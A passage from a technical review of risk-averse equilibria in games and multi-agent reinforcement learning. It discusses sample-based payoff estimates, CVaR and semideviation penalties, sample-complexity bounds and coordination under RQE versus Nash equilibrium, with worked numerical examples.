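### Payoffs estimated from a few samples

Limited data create a similar problem even when the partner is familiar. Gangwani and Sinha study players who don't know the true distribution of payoffs, so they treat a set of sampled payoff tables as the possible states of the world. With a CVaR or semideviation penalty, the players in effect give extra weight to the samples in which they do badly.

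The reweighting can only change how likely observed outcomes are treated as being. If a disaster happens 5 per cent of the time, five samples have a 77 per cent chance of containing no example of it, in which case no value of γ offers any protection against it.

The penalty can also guard against mistaking a lucky option for a good one. Suppose a player chooses between a certain 1 and a bet that pays 2 or 0, and has seen five results of the bet. A risk-neutral player takes the bet if it paid 2 at least three times. A player who uses the semideviation as the penalty, with γ = 1, takes it only if it paid 2 at least four times.

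| True chance of winning | Risk-neutral player takes the bet | Average reward | Risk-averse player takes the bet | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 0.94 | 9% | 0.98 |
| 60% | 68% | 1.14 | 34% | 1.07 |

Caution raises the average reward by about 0.05 if the bet is bad and lowers it by about 0.07 if the bet is good. The penalty therefore improves the average only when uncertain options tend to be worse than they look. That may be true in some settings, but it doesn't make risk aversion beneficial in general.

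A fixed penalty also persists after the uncertainty has gone. Even with unlimited data, the same cautious player would refuse any bet with a mean below about 1.41. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* addresses this with two risk measures, one for chance itself and one for the players' ignorance of the probabilities. The players might be firms that don't know how their rivals' costs are distributed but learn more each round. As the data accumulate, the equilibrium approaches the one for the true distribution, so caution about ignorance gradually stops affecting play. A designer who wanted the highest average reward could keep only the risk measure for ignorance.

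Risk-averse equilibria may take more data to estimate. Horwitz and colleagues prove a bound for preference games in which the number of samples required grows with the square of the largest factor by which the adversary can multiply a probability. For CVaR over the worst fifth of outcomes, that factor is five, so the number of samples required under the bound is at least 25 times what it would be without risk aversion.

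RQE's smoothness is a separate advantage when payoffs are estimates. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, *a* if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. A rule that selects the better equilibrium picks A when *a* is below 1 and B when *a* is above 1. If one player estimates *a* as 0.99 and the other as 1.01, they choose different actions and get nothing. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* uses this game to argue for RQE over Nash equilibrium.

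However, smoothness can lower the players' payoffs. If a = 1 and the entropy weight η is at least 0.5, the game's only RQE is for both players to mix evenly, whatever their risk aversion. They coordinate half the time and earn 0.5 on average instead of 1. With a smaller η, a game can have several RQEs, as the chore game does at β = −0.5, and a small error can again lead players to different equilibria.

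On standard coordination tasks, the paper's RQE agents did about as well as Nash-based agents when paired with familiar partners and were substantially more robust when paired with unfamiliar ones. But RQE agents differ from Nash-based agents in their caution and their tendency to make errors, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made them more robust.
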